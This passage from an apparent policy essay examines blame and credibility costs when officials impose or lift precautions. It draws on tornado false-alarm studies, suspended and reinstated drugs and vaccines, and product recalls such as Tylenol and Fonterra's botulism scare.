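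A cry-wolf effect appears in the laboratory, but only when false alarm rates differ greatly. Surveys of people who live with tornadoes have reached different results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, even though a county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict what residents believed it to be. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim et al., 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the county's actual ratio didn't predict protective action at all. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to shelter. They also overestimated the accuracy of warnings.

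About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to Lim and colleagues. A stronger cry-wolf effect would be odd at that rate, because going to the basement for half an hour is still worthwhile if one warning in four is followed by a tornado. Under the decision model's rule, someone who should act on a 10% chance of danger should keep obeying warnings until nine in ten are false. People who have sat through several false alarms may well understand that the warnings are still worth obeying.

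The best evidence on blame is probably *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues. People who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. This links perceived inaccuracy to a weaker response, but only in what people said they would do. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes made the warnings seem less accurate, so a forecaster can't protect the agency's reputation just by warning less.

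The distinction affects how much weight an official should give to credibility. If a false alarm only annoys people, the official bears most of the loss, and the public gains nothing when the official keeps quiet to avoid it. If a false alarm leads people to ignore the next warning, somebody may die, and a conscientious official should take that into account. The casualty figures suggest this second effect may be large, but the later survey suggests it is small. On balance, a moderate number of false alarms probably does little harm to compliance, but an agency whose warnings were nearly always wrong shouldn't count on that.

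None of this research is about lifting a precaution. A tornado warning expires on its own, usually within an hour, so nobody has to announce a change of mind. Any loss of trust comes from the false alarm, and an official who lifted a longer restriction early would presumably face the same loss.

### Victims with names

A missed harm has identifiable victims. In 2009 an earthquake killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, six days after seven scientists and officials had met to assess the risk. In October 2012 a court sentenced them to six years in prison for manslaughter and ordered them to pay €7.8 million in damages. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) attributes the verdict to hindsight. That may be too simple, because prosecutors argued that the group had wrongly reassured residents, a complaint about what its members said before the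 earthquake. An appeal court acquitted six of the seven in 2014. Even so, an official who has read about the case might understandably prefer a false alarm to a missed harm.

Needless precautions have victims as well, but they are harder to find. If a regulator bans a useful drug, some patients who would have recovered get worse, and nobody can say which ones. Nor can anyone identify the people whom a necessary ban saves. The pressure towards caution should therefore be strongest where a missed harm is easy to trace and a needless precaution is hard to prove needless.

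An official's caution can depend heavily on how often each kind of mistake comes to light. Suppose an official cares only about blame, and is blamed ten times as heavily for a missed harm as for a false alarm. Investigators nearly always find the cause of an air crash, while perhaps one needless grounding in five is found to be needless. This official grounds the fleet once the chance of danger passes 2%. With a drug that slightly raises the rate of a common disease, investigators might trace one missed harm in ten, while half of all needless suspensions come to light. The official now waits until the chance of danger passes 33%. If the sensible threshold is 10% in both cases, the official is much too cautious about aircraft and much too slow to suspend the drug.

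Just after a disaster, people can picture what prevention is for. Healy and Malhotra mention the heavy spending after the attacks of September 2001 on airport security, which every passenger could see. But that awareness can fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called hurricane protection the top concern, though the two questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller. Officials are therefore likely to impose too many precautions against the most recent disaster and too few against disasters that nobody remembers.

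Fear of blame for a false alarm and fear of blame for a missed harm oppose each other when an official is deciding whether to start a precaution. Once the precaution is in place, both mostly favour keeping it, since lifting it exposes the false alarm and risks a missed harm with identifiable victims. The main pressure to lift it comes from groups that suffer visibly from the restriction and can say so, as the airlines did in April 2010. When the people harmed by a needless precaution are scattered or don't know it is harming them, an official has little to fear from leaving it in place.

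## Drugs and vaccines suspended and then allowed back

Drug regulators and manufacturers sometimes suspend a medicine and later allow it back, and both decisions usually leave a public record. The table lists five cases.

| Product | Used against | Stopped | Allowed back | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotronex (alosetron) | Irritable bowel syndrome | November 2000 | June 2002 | Women with severe symptoms only, through enrolled doctors |
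| Tysabri (natalizumab) | Multiple sclerosis | February 2005 | June 2006 | Compulsory registration and monitoring |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | COVID-19 | March 2021, in much of Europe | March 2021, in most of those countries | Few limits at first, then age limits in many countries from April |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | COVID-19 | 13 April 2021, in the US | 23 April 2021 | A warning about blood clots |
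| Elevidys | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | July 2025, in the US | July 2025 | Only patients who can walk |

Each of the five products had a real risk, which remained when the product was allowed back. The officials who lifted the restrictions had decided that the harm was rare enough, or the benefit to some patients large enough, to accept the risk. Their decision is harder to defend than lifting a restriction on something harmless, because more people may be hurt afterwards.

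### Lotronex

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Lotronex in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome, a condition that can be disabling but isn't fatal. By 10 November, the FDA had received 70 reports of serious harm, including bowel damage from poor blood flow, blocked or ruptured bowels, and deaths. According to FDA (2000), officials met the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, on 28 November to discuss either restricting the drug's distribution or withdrawing it. The FDA was willing to accept restricted distribution, but the company chose to withdraw the drug.

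Thousands of patients protested the withdrawal of Lotronex, saying that nothing else had helped them, according to California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market*. Other critics thought the FDA had been too slow. Before the withdrawal, a Los Angeles Times investigation had accused FDA officials of playing down safety questions and siding with the manufacturer, according to California Healthline's *LOTRONEX*. Public Citizen, a consumer group, later obtained an internal FDA memo on the drug's dangers, written twelve days before the withdrawal. Its *Letter on Dangers of Alosetron (Lotronex)* added cases from the agency's database.

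The fiercest attack came from Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, in a 2001 commentary called *Lotronex and the FDA: a fatal erosion of integrity*. According to the Los Angeles Times article *British Medical Journal Blasts FDA on Lotronex*, Horton accused the FDA of endangering lives and serving the drug industry, and blamed industry funding and pressure from Congress. The Lancet had itself published a trial in March 2000 that described the drug as "well tolerated". Horton was angry about how the agency had handled the danger, and he wrote a year before Lotronex returned, so his attack can't have been a punishment for bringing it back.

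Lotronex returned to the market in June 2002. The FDA limited it to women with severe, diarrhoea-predominant symptoms who had not responded to conventional treatment, and doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme (FDA, 2002). The agency had never before let a drug return after a safety withdrawal, according to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002). "There was a lot of pressure not to do it," said Victor Raczkowski, an FDA official, who attributed the decision to strong demand from patients.

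The rules on who could take the drug had changed since 2000, but nothing had made it look safer. California Healthline reported 163 hospitalisations and seven deaths from its nine months on sale. A woman with mild symptoms loses little if the drug is unavailable, while one who is housebound and has tried everything else loses a great deal, so the same risk can justify a ban for the first and not for the second. Patient demand was therefore evidence of how much the withdrawal was harming people, as well as a source of pressure on the FDA.

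Public Citizen thought the new terms were far too loose. *Bowel drug to go back on market* reports that its analyst wanted the FDA to allow the drug only for research, and only for women who had already used it without harm. At the very least, he wanted the FDA to restrict prescribing to registered gastroenterologists and set up a patient registry. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of people blaming a regulator for lifting a restriction. But Public Citizen complained that the drug would hurt more patients, and it would presumably have objected just as strongly if the FDA had never spoken against Lotronex. The complaint is therefore not evidence of an audience cost in the strict sense.

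### Tysabri

The FDA approved Tysabri in November 2004. On 28 February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended it after patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. Two had died. The FDA also stopped the clinical trials.

The suspension gave the companies time to look for more cases. According to Elan (2006), the companies and outside experts checked more than 3,000 patients who had taken the drug and found no confirmed PML beyond the three known cases. That put the risk at roughly one in a thousand, though with only three cases the true figure could easily have been two or three times higher. This was still a much better basis for a decision than was available in February 2005, when nobody knew whether dozens more patients had undiagnosed infections.

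The re-examination led the FDA to let a trial resume in February 2006, according to the agency's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab*. In March its advisory committee of outside experts unanimously recommended the drug's return, provided that patients were registered and had regular check-ups. The FDA agreed in June. It generally recommended the drug for patients whom other treatments had failed, and only as a sole treatment for their multiple sclerosis, according to slides by Katz, an FDA neurologist. MDedge reports that doctors, infusion centres and their pharmacies also had to register, and that the label included an instruction to stop treatment at the first sign of PML.

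FDAnews reports that the FDA acknowledged in 2006 that there would be further deaths, and that Steven Galson, who ran its drug centre, called this "one of the very rare cases" of a withdrawn drug returning. More patients did die. By January 2012 the FDA had counted 201 cases of PML among about 96,600 patients worldwide, or two in a thousand, and it kept the drug on the market. Because officials had said they expected deaths, the new cases did not show that they had been wrong to bring the drug back.

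Tysabri's return seems to have caused much less anger than Lotronex's. This is probably mostly because Tysabri treats multiple sclerosis, which is more serious than the irritable bowel syndrome that Lotronex treats. The FDA could also cite a systematic search for cases and a unanimous vote by outside advisers, which would have made it harder to argue that the agency had just given in to pressure.

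### The AstraZeneca pauses

Jain and Lorgelly (2022) write in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* that by 10 March 2021 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, had 30 reports of blood clots among about 5 million people who had received the vaccine. The EMA said this was no higher than the rate in the general population, and the World Health Organization advised countries to keep using the vaccine. Denmark and two other Nordic countries suspended it on 11 March anyway, and 18 countries had done so by 15 March. On 18 March the EMA announced that the benefits outweighed the risk, and 15 governments resumed vaccinations with it within hours.

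Most of the criticism was about the decision to pause, which critics feared would frighten people away from vaccines during an epidemic. But the EMA later confirmed that the vaccine could cause a rare clotting disorder, and from the second week of April, 12 of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study stopped giving it to younger people. Those of the 12 that had paused and resumed restricted the vaccine twice within about a month.

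Public confidence could have changed because of the news about clots, the decision to pause or the decision to resume. Most studies combine at least two of these. Surveys in three countries separate them a little, because their respondents had been through different parts of the sequence:

- University of Stirling's *AstraZeneca suspension did not impact vaccine intentions* reports on people in Britain, which never paused the vaccine.
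- ScienceNews' *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness despite Oxford-AstraZeneca pause* describes a survey of almost 1,500 Danes, questioned in February and again during Denmark's pause.
- de Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, ran one Dutch survey shortly before the pause and another after vaccinations had resumed, with 2,628 responses in total.

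| Country | What had happened by the second survey | Willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | News of clots, and pauses abroad | No effect found |
| Denmark | News of clots, and a pause | 89% before, 89% after |
| Netherlands | News of clots, a pause and a resumption | No significant change |

The surveys differ too much to compare their results directly, but none of the three steps seems to have put many people off vaccination altogether. Dutch respondents' trust in their government's vaccination campaign did fall, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to take the AstraZeneca vaccine than COVID-19 vaccines in general, by 0.7 points. Both results could reflect the clots themselves, which would have worried people however well officials had behaved.

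Larger studies found more damage to vaccine acceptance. Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, used daily data from eight Western countries and found that acceptance fell in several of them, partly in response to suspensions elsewhere. Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022), in *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, compared 17 countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine with 11 that did not, using answers from 35,390 unvaccinated people. After 16 March 2021, the share who said they were unlikely to take any COVID-19 vaccine rose 5 to 8 percentage points more in the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's than in the others.

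The pause may not have caused all of that rise. Agosti and colleagues' "after" period runs from 16 to 28 March, and most of the suspending countries had resumed by the 19th, so their estimate covers both the pause and the resumption. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) tracked hesitancy week by week and found that it rose 4 points just after the suspensions. The rise soon faded, and it came almost entirely from people with low trust in science.

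### What happened when governments resumed

Only one of these studies looks directly at the lifting of a suspension. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) uses a survey of 696 people in Luxembourg and nearby regions that happened to be running at the time. It compares people who finished the survey shortly before the EMA's press conference at 5 p.m. on 18 March with people who finished it shortly after. The estimated share willing to take a vaccine rose from about 33% to 82%, a gain of 49 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21 to 83).

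A jump of that size is hard to believe. Across the whole survey period, 83% of respondents were willing, so the result implies that willingness collapsed and then recovered completely within days, while other surveys found changes of a few points. The main estimate rests on about 130 people who answered near the cutoff. The share of women in the sample also appears to rise by 23 points at the cutoff, and the share of Luxembourg nationals by 21. Neither change is statistically significant, but with so few people the tests could easily miss a real shift in who was answering. (Adjusting for these characteristics left the estimate almost unchanged, which is somewhat reassuring.)

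The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Albanese and colleagues tried false cutoffs on other days and found no significant jumps. If people had rejected the vaccine to punish governments for changing their minds, willingness should have fallen on 18 March, and there is no sign that it did. But the EMA's reassurance and the governments' decisions came within hours of each other, so the study can't show whether resuming would have helped without that reassurance. Albanese and colleagues also note that AstraZeneca injections in Luxembourg rose sharply afterwards, but this is weak support, because a suspension keeps injections low regardless of demand.

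Jain and Lorgelly compared actual vaccination rates in 19 countries that paused and resumed the AstraZeneca vaccine with those in 9 that never paused it. They left out Denmark and Norway because neither had resumed. Pausing was associated with a fall of 0.52 percentage points in the share of adults who had received a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine, and 1.49 points in the share who had received both doses. For the AstraZeneca vaccine alone, first doses were 0.56 points higher in the countries that paused. None of these differences was statistically significant.

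This is the right comparison for an official deciding whether to start a precaution, because it measures pausing and then resuming against doing nothing. The result is encouraging but not very precise. The reported *P* value of 0.86 for first doses implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate loss. Petersen and colleagues' finding also complicates the comparison, because if pauses frightened people in neighbouring countries too, the difference between the two groups would understate the harm.

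An official who has already paused a drug or vaccine must now compare resuming it with keeping it suspended. Denmark kept AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine out of its rollout. In *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca*, the Danish Health Authority explained that the epidemic was under control and that other vaccines were available. Keeping the restriction therefore did Denmark little harm, and even a small risk from the vaccine was enough to justify it.

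Buhl, Jacobsen and colleagues surveyed 3,794 people in six EU countries in 2022 for the EMA (*Public's perspective on COVID-19 adenovirus vector vaccines after thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, 2024). In Denmark, 61% said news of the clotting disorder had changed their willingness to take the AstraZeneca or Johnson & Johnson vaccine, more than in any other country surveyed. But fewer than 30% of Danes were less willing to take COVID-19 vaccines in future. Buhl and colleagues suggest that Danish openness about the risk protected trust in other vaccines.

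That may be so, but the share who were less willing was also below 30% in Portugal and the Netherlands, which had paused and then resumed. In Latvia and Slovenia, which had also paused, the figures were 69% and 52%. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that resuming does either more or less damage than keeping the suspension. It also relied on people's memories of the previous year, and only about 130 Danes answered these questions.

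### The Johnson & Johnson pause

American officials recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April 2021, after six reports of a rare blood clot in the brain. They ended the pause ten days later, when they knew of 15 confirmed cases of the clotting disorder after nearly 8 million doses. The risk was clearer by then, and still small compared with the benefit. The vaccine returned with a warning aimed especially at women under 50.

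Mukherjee (2021) reported in *Public confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine has dropped* that the White House was soon promoting a poll in which the pause had raised confidence in COVID-19 vaccines, while other polling suggested that trust in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine had fallen sharply. PolitiFact's *Did Johnson & Johnson pause harm vaccine confidence?* compared several polls and found a similar split, with general willingness to get vaccinated mostly holding up while trust in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was low and falling.

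Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed 89,083 American adults online about their general willingness to be vaccinated between late March and mid-May. Among those not yet vaccinated, the hesitant share rose by 0.4 percentage points a day during the pause, but it had been rising faster before the pause, by 0.7 points a day, and it stayed level afterwards.

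But unvaccinated people were a changing group. Suppose 60 out of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant. If ten of the other 40 get their injection, the hesitant share of those who remain rises to 67%, although nobody has changed their mind. Salmon and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction:

| | Before the pause | During the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated, as a share of all respondents | 68% | 64% | 61% |
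| Hesitant, as a share of the unvaccinated | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Unvaccinated and hesitant, as a share of all respondents | 42% | 43% | 40% |

By the measure in the last row, hesitancy barely changed during the pause and fell slightly after officials lifted it. Part of that fall could be because the researchers switched to a second questionnaire at the end of April. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) reports a different check, in which researchers recontacted 1,143 unvaccinated people during the pause and found that their attitudes were stable, with a slight shift in favour of vaccination.

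Confidence in the vaccine itself fell much more. According to YouGov, the share of Americans who considered it safe fell from 52% before the pause to 37% just after the announcement. By mid-May, about three weeks after the pause ended, it was back up to 45%, which made up a little over half of the loss. Rader and colleagues (2023) surveyed 401,398 people before, during and after the pause for *Persistent drop in confidence following US recommended pause of Ad26.COV2.S vaccine administration*, and found a widespread loss of confidence in this vaccine that persisted after the pause ended.

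Some of that loss was reasonable, because the vaccine did carry a previously unknown risk, but some came from people overestimating that risk. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed two groups of unvaccinated people the official explanation, which mentioned "a small number of reports". When asked to guess the number, 69% of one group and 47% of the other guessed 100 or more. Nearly half of each group said the pause had reduced their confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but about three quarters said it hadn't changed their intentions about the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines.

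All these figures measure confidence in vaccines, not support for the officials who paused one. Salmon and colleagues come closest to measuring that support. After reading about the pause, 34% of their respondents said they trusted the vaccine safety system more and 40% reported no change, which leaves about 26% who trusted it less. Prior trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, made a large difference:

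| | Trusted the safety system more | Trusted it less |
|---|---|---|
| People who trusted the CDC | 47% | 13% |
| People who did not trust the CDC | 19% | 52% |

More people gained trust than lost it. Pausing seems to improve an agency's reputation if it is already good and worsen it if people already distrust the agency. But the researchers asked about the pause as a whole, after it had ended, so the answers can't show the separate effect of lifting it.

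### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. In 2024 a senior FDA official, Peter Marks, overruled the agency's reviewers and widened the drug's approval, although its main trial had missed its primary goal. By June 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and the manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, stopped supplying the drug for such patients. In July the public learned of a third death, in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus to carry the gene.

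On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused, then agreed three days later. It had already stopped supplying patients who couldn't walk, so the new halt mostly affected boys who could. The evidence of danger to them was indirect. Families and conservative commentators attacked the FDA. On 28 July the agency recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk, and announced that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the drug. Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of gene therapies, left the agency the next day and returned within two weeks.

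It is hard to tell whether evidence or pressure ended this halt. The finding about the boy in Brazil was real evidence, but it didn't remove the original reason for the halt, which the FDA had requested before announcing that it was investigating his death. Either way, the official suffered for imposing the restriction, and his loudest critics wanted it lifted. In November 2025 the FDA gave the drug its strongest type of warning and formally limited it to patients aged four or over who can walk, which was close to the position before the July halt.

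### The penalty for acting late

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) is an example of a precaution that came too late. The FDA approved it in 1999. A large trial published in November 2000 found about four times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The FDA added the result to the drug's label in April 2002. Vioxx stayed on sale until September 2004, when a trial found about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo.

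Two months later David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told a Senate committee that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He described the agency as virtually defenceless against another such drug. Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA new powers to order safety studies, label changes and limits on distribution.

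None of the five returns led to anything on this scale. Outcome bias explains some of the difference, but most of it is because Vioxx hurt far more people. An official choosing between precautions and delay still has to consider the whole penalty. In these cases, the decision model's penalty for acting late, *b*, looks much larger than the reversal cost, *c*, which should make regulators quicker to suspend a drug. This may have affected Tysabri, which its makers suspended five months after Merck withdrew Vioxx.

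The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power depends on its reputation with many audiences, including doctors, patients, companies and Congress. They may judge the agency by its results, its concern for patients, its scientific skill or its respect for procedure, and a decision that improves its reputation in one of these areas can damage it in another. The FDA is careful about approving drugs partly because a bad drug has identifiable victims.

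After approval, the same concern for reputation can discourage the FDA from acting, because withdrawing a drug suggests that the agency was wrong to approve it. Carpenter describes how the scientists who approve drugs had more power within the agency than those who monitored them afterwards. This fits the slow response to Vioxx and the complaints about Lotronex in 2000, when critics accused the FDA of defending its earlier decision. A regulator that fears seeming inconsistent can therefore suspend a drug too late.

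Carpenter's account also suggests why regulators may like bringing drugs back with restrictions. If the FDA brings back a withdrawn drug on its old terms, it seems to admit that either the approval or the withdrawal was a mistake. If it brings the drug back for fewer patients, it can say that the drug was always useful for some people and that the original approval was too broad. This admits a smaller mistake and lets the withdrawal still look sensible.

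### Did restrictions reduce the blame?

It is hard to tell from these cases whether restricting a product on its return reduces criticism, because regulators restrict products that look more dangerous relative to their benefits, and people are most likely to oppose the return of those products. Lotronex came back under tight restrictions and drew the clearest criticism for its return, while the two vaccines came back with few limits and were criticized mostly for the pause. But a vaccine that causes a few clots per million doses during a pandemic is much easier to defend than a bowel drug that has killed several people in nine months.

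Restrictions changed what the critics asked for. Public Citizen's minimum demands for Lotronex were narrower prescribing and a patient registry, which would have limited the drug further without keeping it off the market. The FDA required registration when it brought back Tysabri, so critics had less to demand, short of a ban on a drug that patients with a serious disease wanted.

Restricted returns also seem to have lasted longer. Both vaccines came back widely available, but many European countries restricted the AstraZeneca vaccine within weeks, and in May 2022 the FDA limited the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take another. Tysabri, which returned with restrictions, stayed on the market through 201 cases of PML. A regulator who lifts only part of a restriction may therefore avoid some later blame, even if doing so doesn't reduce blame at the time.

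The surveys suggest that confidence stayed level or recovered when the vaccines returned, and the strongest critics of Lotronex's return objected to the drug's danger. None of this looks like punishment for officials changing their minds. The penalty could be much larger if a drug killed people after officials lifted a restriction on it, but when officials expected that, they would probably have left the drug off the market.

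Vioxx may be one of those cases. In February 2005 an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that Merck could bring it back, but Merck never did. The company was facing thousands of lawsuits, and any new heart attack among patients taking Vioxx would have added to them. Lotronex was the first drug the FDA let back after a safety withdrawal, and such returns were still very rare four years later. Fear of blame would explain their rarity, but so would the fact that most drugs withdrawn for safety reasons are too dangerous to bring back.

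## Product recalls and public warnings that proved unnecessary

Most product recalls end without a public reversal, whereas a suspended drug can return only if a regulator publicly lifts the suspension. The company repairs the car, replaces the part or refunds the price, and later sells a corrected version. It never has to announce that the original product was safe, and usually the original wasn't. A company that expects to be punished over a recall expects most of the punishment when it announces the recall.

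People also use the word "recall" loosely. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) point out in *What Is and Isn't a Product Recall* that Boeing responded to the 737 Max crashes with a "service bulletin" and the American aviation regulator with a "directive", while the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called for a recall. The FDA has five terms for what seem to be similar actions, including "correction" and "market withdrawal". A company that picks a milder word has less to retract later, but its customers may take the danger less seriously.

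A public warning about food is more like a drug suspension, because someone eventually has to say that people can eat the food again. By then the unsold tomatoes have rotted, so ending the warning helps growers sell only their next crop. They therefore have reason to be angry about a false alarm no matter how promptly officials withdraw it.

### How investors react to early recalls

Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, studied recalls announced through the US Consumer Product Safety Commission from 1996 to 2007. They compared proactive recalls, in which the company moved early, with passive ones, in which it held back. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. Share prices did worse after proactive recalls than after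 passive ones, whatever the characteristics of the company and the product.

Chen and colleagues explain this as signalling. Investors can't inspect the defect, so they guess its size from the company's behaviour, and a company that recalls a product quickly looks as if it had no choice. Suppose half of defects are severe and will cost the company 10, and half are mild and will cost 2. Companies recall early in 80% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones. Investors who see an early recall should put the chance of a severe defect at 73% and the expected cost at 7.8. After a late recall, the figures are 22% and 3.8. The company's market value therefore falls about twice as much after an early recall, even though investors don't object to early recalls themselves.

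Another possible explanation is that an event study measures only how investors react to news they did not expect. Suppose one company's shares fall 3% on the day it recalls a product early. Another company's shares fall 2% when newspapers report injuries, and 2% more when it later recalls the product. A study of the recall dates would show a fall of 3% for the early company and 2% for the late one, even though the late one lost more overall.

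Later research doesn't agree on the direction. *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) found that the stock market punished delay in American car recalls. *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction* found that in China, too, companies that recalled passively lost more than those that acted early. However, it covers only 29 announcements by Chinese listed companies between 2002 and 2008, so a few bad cases could account for the difference.

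Some of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "early". Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025), in *Recall Campaign Timing*, distinguish between whether a company is the first in its industry to recall, how long it acts before or after a competitor with a similar product, and how long owners wait between the company's report to the regulator and the news that a repair is ready. A company could be early by one of these measures and late by another.

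The first carmaker to announce a recall seems to suffer a larger stock-market penalty than the competitors that follow. *Hiding in the Herd*, a study by Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues described in Roddel (2021), found that one carmaker's recall tends to set off a cluster of recalls by its competitors. The penalty differed by as much as 67% between the recall that started a cluster and those that followed, according to Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together*, which names Toyota as the one exception to the pattern of waiting. The researchers conclude that carmakers time their recalls, consciously or not, to reduce the penalty. Clusters could also have innocent causes, since carmakers share suppliers and one company's faulty airbag may lead others to check their own.

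The incentive to wait also depends on how much a company still hopes to sell. *Before It's Too Late* models a manufacturer that chooses how hard to investigate a defect and when to recall the product. In the model, the manufacturer considers delaying the recall if it notices the defect early in the product's life or if publicity would badly hurt sales. Data from the car industry supported the model. An early recall, however, would keep the largest number of defective products off the road.

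In a review of research on recalls, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) report that managers may suppress voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent and damaging their own job prospects. This is the incompetence cost again, but here it arises before anyone has reversed a decision. None of these studies measures a penalty for lifting a precaution. They suggest that fear of a penalty delays recalls, but they leave it unclear whether that fear is justified.

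### Tylenol's return

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that somebody had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles, at a cost of roughly $100 million. Tylenol's market share fell from over a third to under a tenth. In November the company brought the capsules back in triple-sealed packaging, and within about a year Tylenol had regained most of its share.

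The danger was real, but only a handful of the bottles had been poisoned, so nearly all of the recall was unnecessary in hindsight. Hardly anyone seems to have held that against Johnson & Johnson, and customers did not punish it for putting the capsules back on sale. The company could explain unusually well what had changed, since the poison had come from outside the factory and anyone could see the new seals.

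In 1986 another woman died from a poisoned Tylenol capsule, and the company stopped selling its over-the-counter medicines in capsules. The brand survived that as well. The case shows that a company can lift a precaution, see harm follow and still keep its customers, but business schools teach it because it went so well, so it is weak evidence about the typical recall.

### Fonterra's botulism scare

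Fonterra is a co-operative that handles nearly 90% of New Zealand's dairy production. In May 2012 one of its plants reprocessed some whey protein, which might have contained fragments of a broken torch lens, through pipes that staff had not cleaned properly. The following year, a product made with it for the food company Danone had very high bacteria counts. On 21 June 2013 a Fonterra manager approved "toxin testing" without realising this meant testing for *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that causes botulism.

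On 2 August Fonterra told the Ministry for Primary Industries that the bacterium was "confirmed". The laboratory, which was not accredited for the test, had written "likely". By then, 37.8 tonnes of whey protein had gone into thousands of tonnes of other products, including infant formula, and Danone later recalled 7.5 million cans and pouches. On 28 August the ministry announced that two American laboratories had identified the bacterium as *Clostridium sporogenes*, which is harmless.

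The official investigation approved of the recall. According to the Government Inquiry into the Whey Protein Concentrate Contamination Incident's *The WPC80 Incident* (2014), the ministry "quite rightly" urged companies to recall products without waiting for conclusive tests. The inquiry's complaints were about how the alarm came about and how badly everyone handled it:

- Fonterra had waited six weeks after approving the test before it told the ministry or its customers.
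- It took another 16 days to trace the affected products. Its figure for the powder supplied to Danone rose from 590.5 tonnes to about 1,759, and it described several of the figures along the way as "final".
- On 3 August the ministry advised parents to switch to formula for younger babies. Less than 11 hours later, Danone's subsidiary Nutricia recalled some of that formula too.

The precaution ended in two steps, so we can see how people reacted to each. On 12 August the ministry narrowed its warning from all batches of the affected formula to specific ones, based on a ten-page briefing with a risk assessment. Nutricia updated its recall notice at the same time. The Government Inquiry found that this reassured consumers and retailers, and thought that similar coordination from the start would have prevented much of the confusion. It criticised changes to advice only when they contradicted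 someone else's advice.

The second step was to withdraw the warning, and the critics of this step wanted it taken sooner. The ministry received preliminary results on 23 August but withheld them for five days until the laboratories had confirmed them. Some people told the inquiry that earlier disclosure might have calmed the situation. On 28 August, the day the final results arrived, Fonterra publicly pressed the ministry to release them. The inquiry sided with the ministry because the preliminary results might have changed again.

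Danone put the cost of the recall at about €350 million, cancelled its supply contracts with Fonterra and began arbitration. The tribunal awarded it €105 million, or NZ$183 million, according to Scoop's *Fonterra cuts forecast 2018 per-share earnings on Danone*. Fonterra had recorded a contingent liability of only NZ$14 million. The head of the division responsible resigned within two weeks of the alarm, and a court later fined Fonterra NZ$300,000 for food safety offences that included failing to notify the authorities in time.

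The fine and the inquiry's criticism were partly for raising the alarm late, while the arbitration award was for the cost of a recall that turned out to be needless. Fonterra's managers could conclude that they should report suspicions sooner, which would have left less product to recall, or that they should avoid testing for botulism at all. The Government Inquiry lists Fonterra's decision to test for it, without properly considering why, among the immediate causes of the crisis. That criticism is fair, given the choice of laboratory, but a nervous manager could easily take it as advice to test less.

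### The cucumbers from Spain

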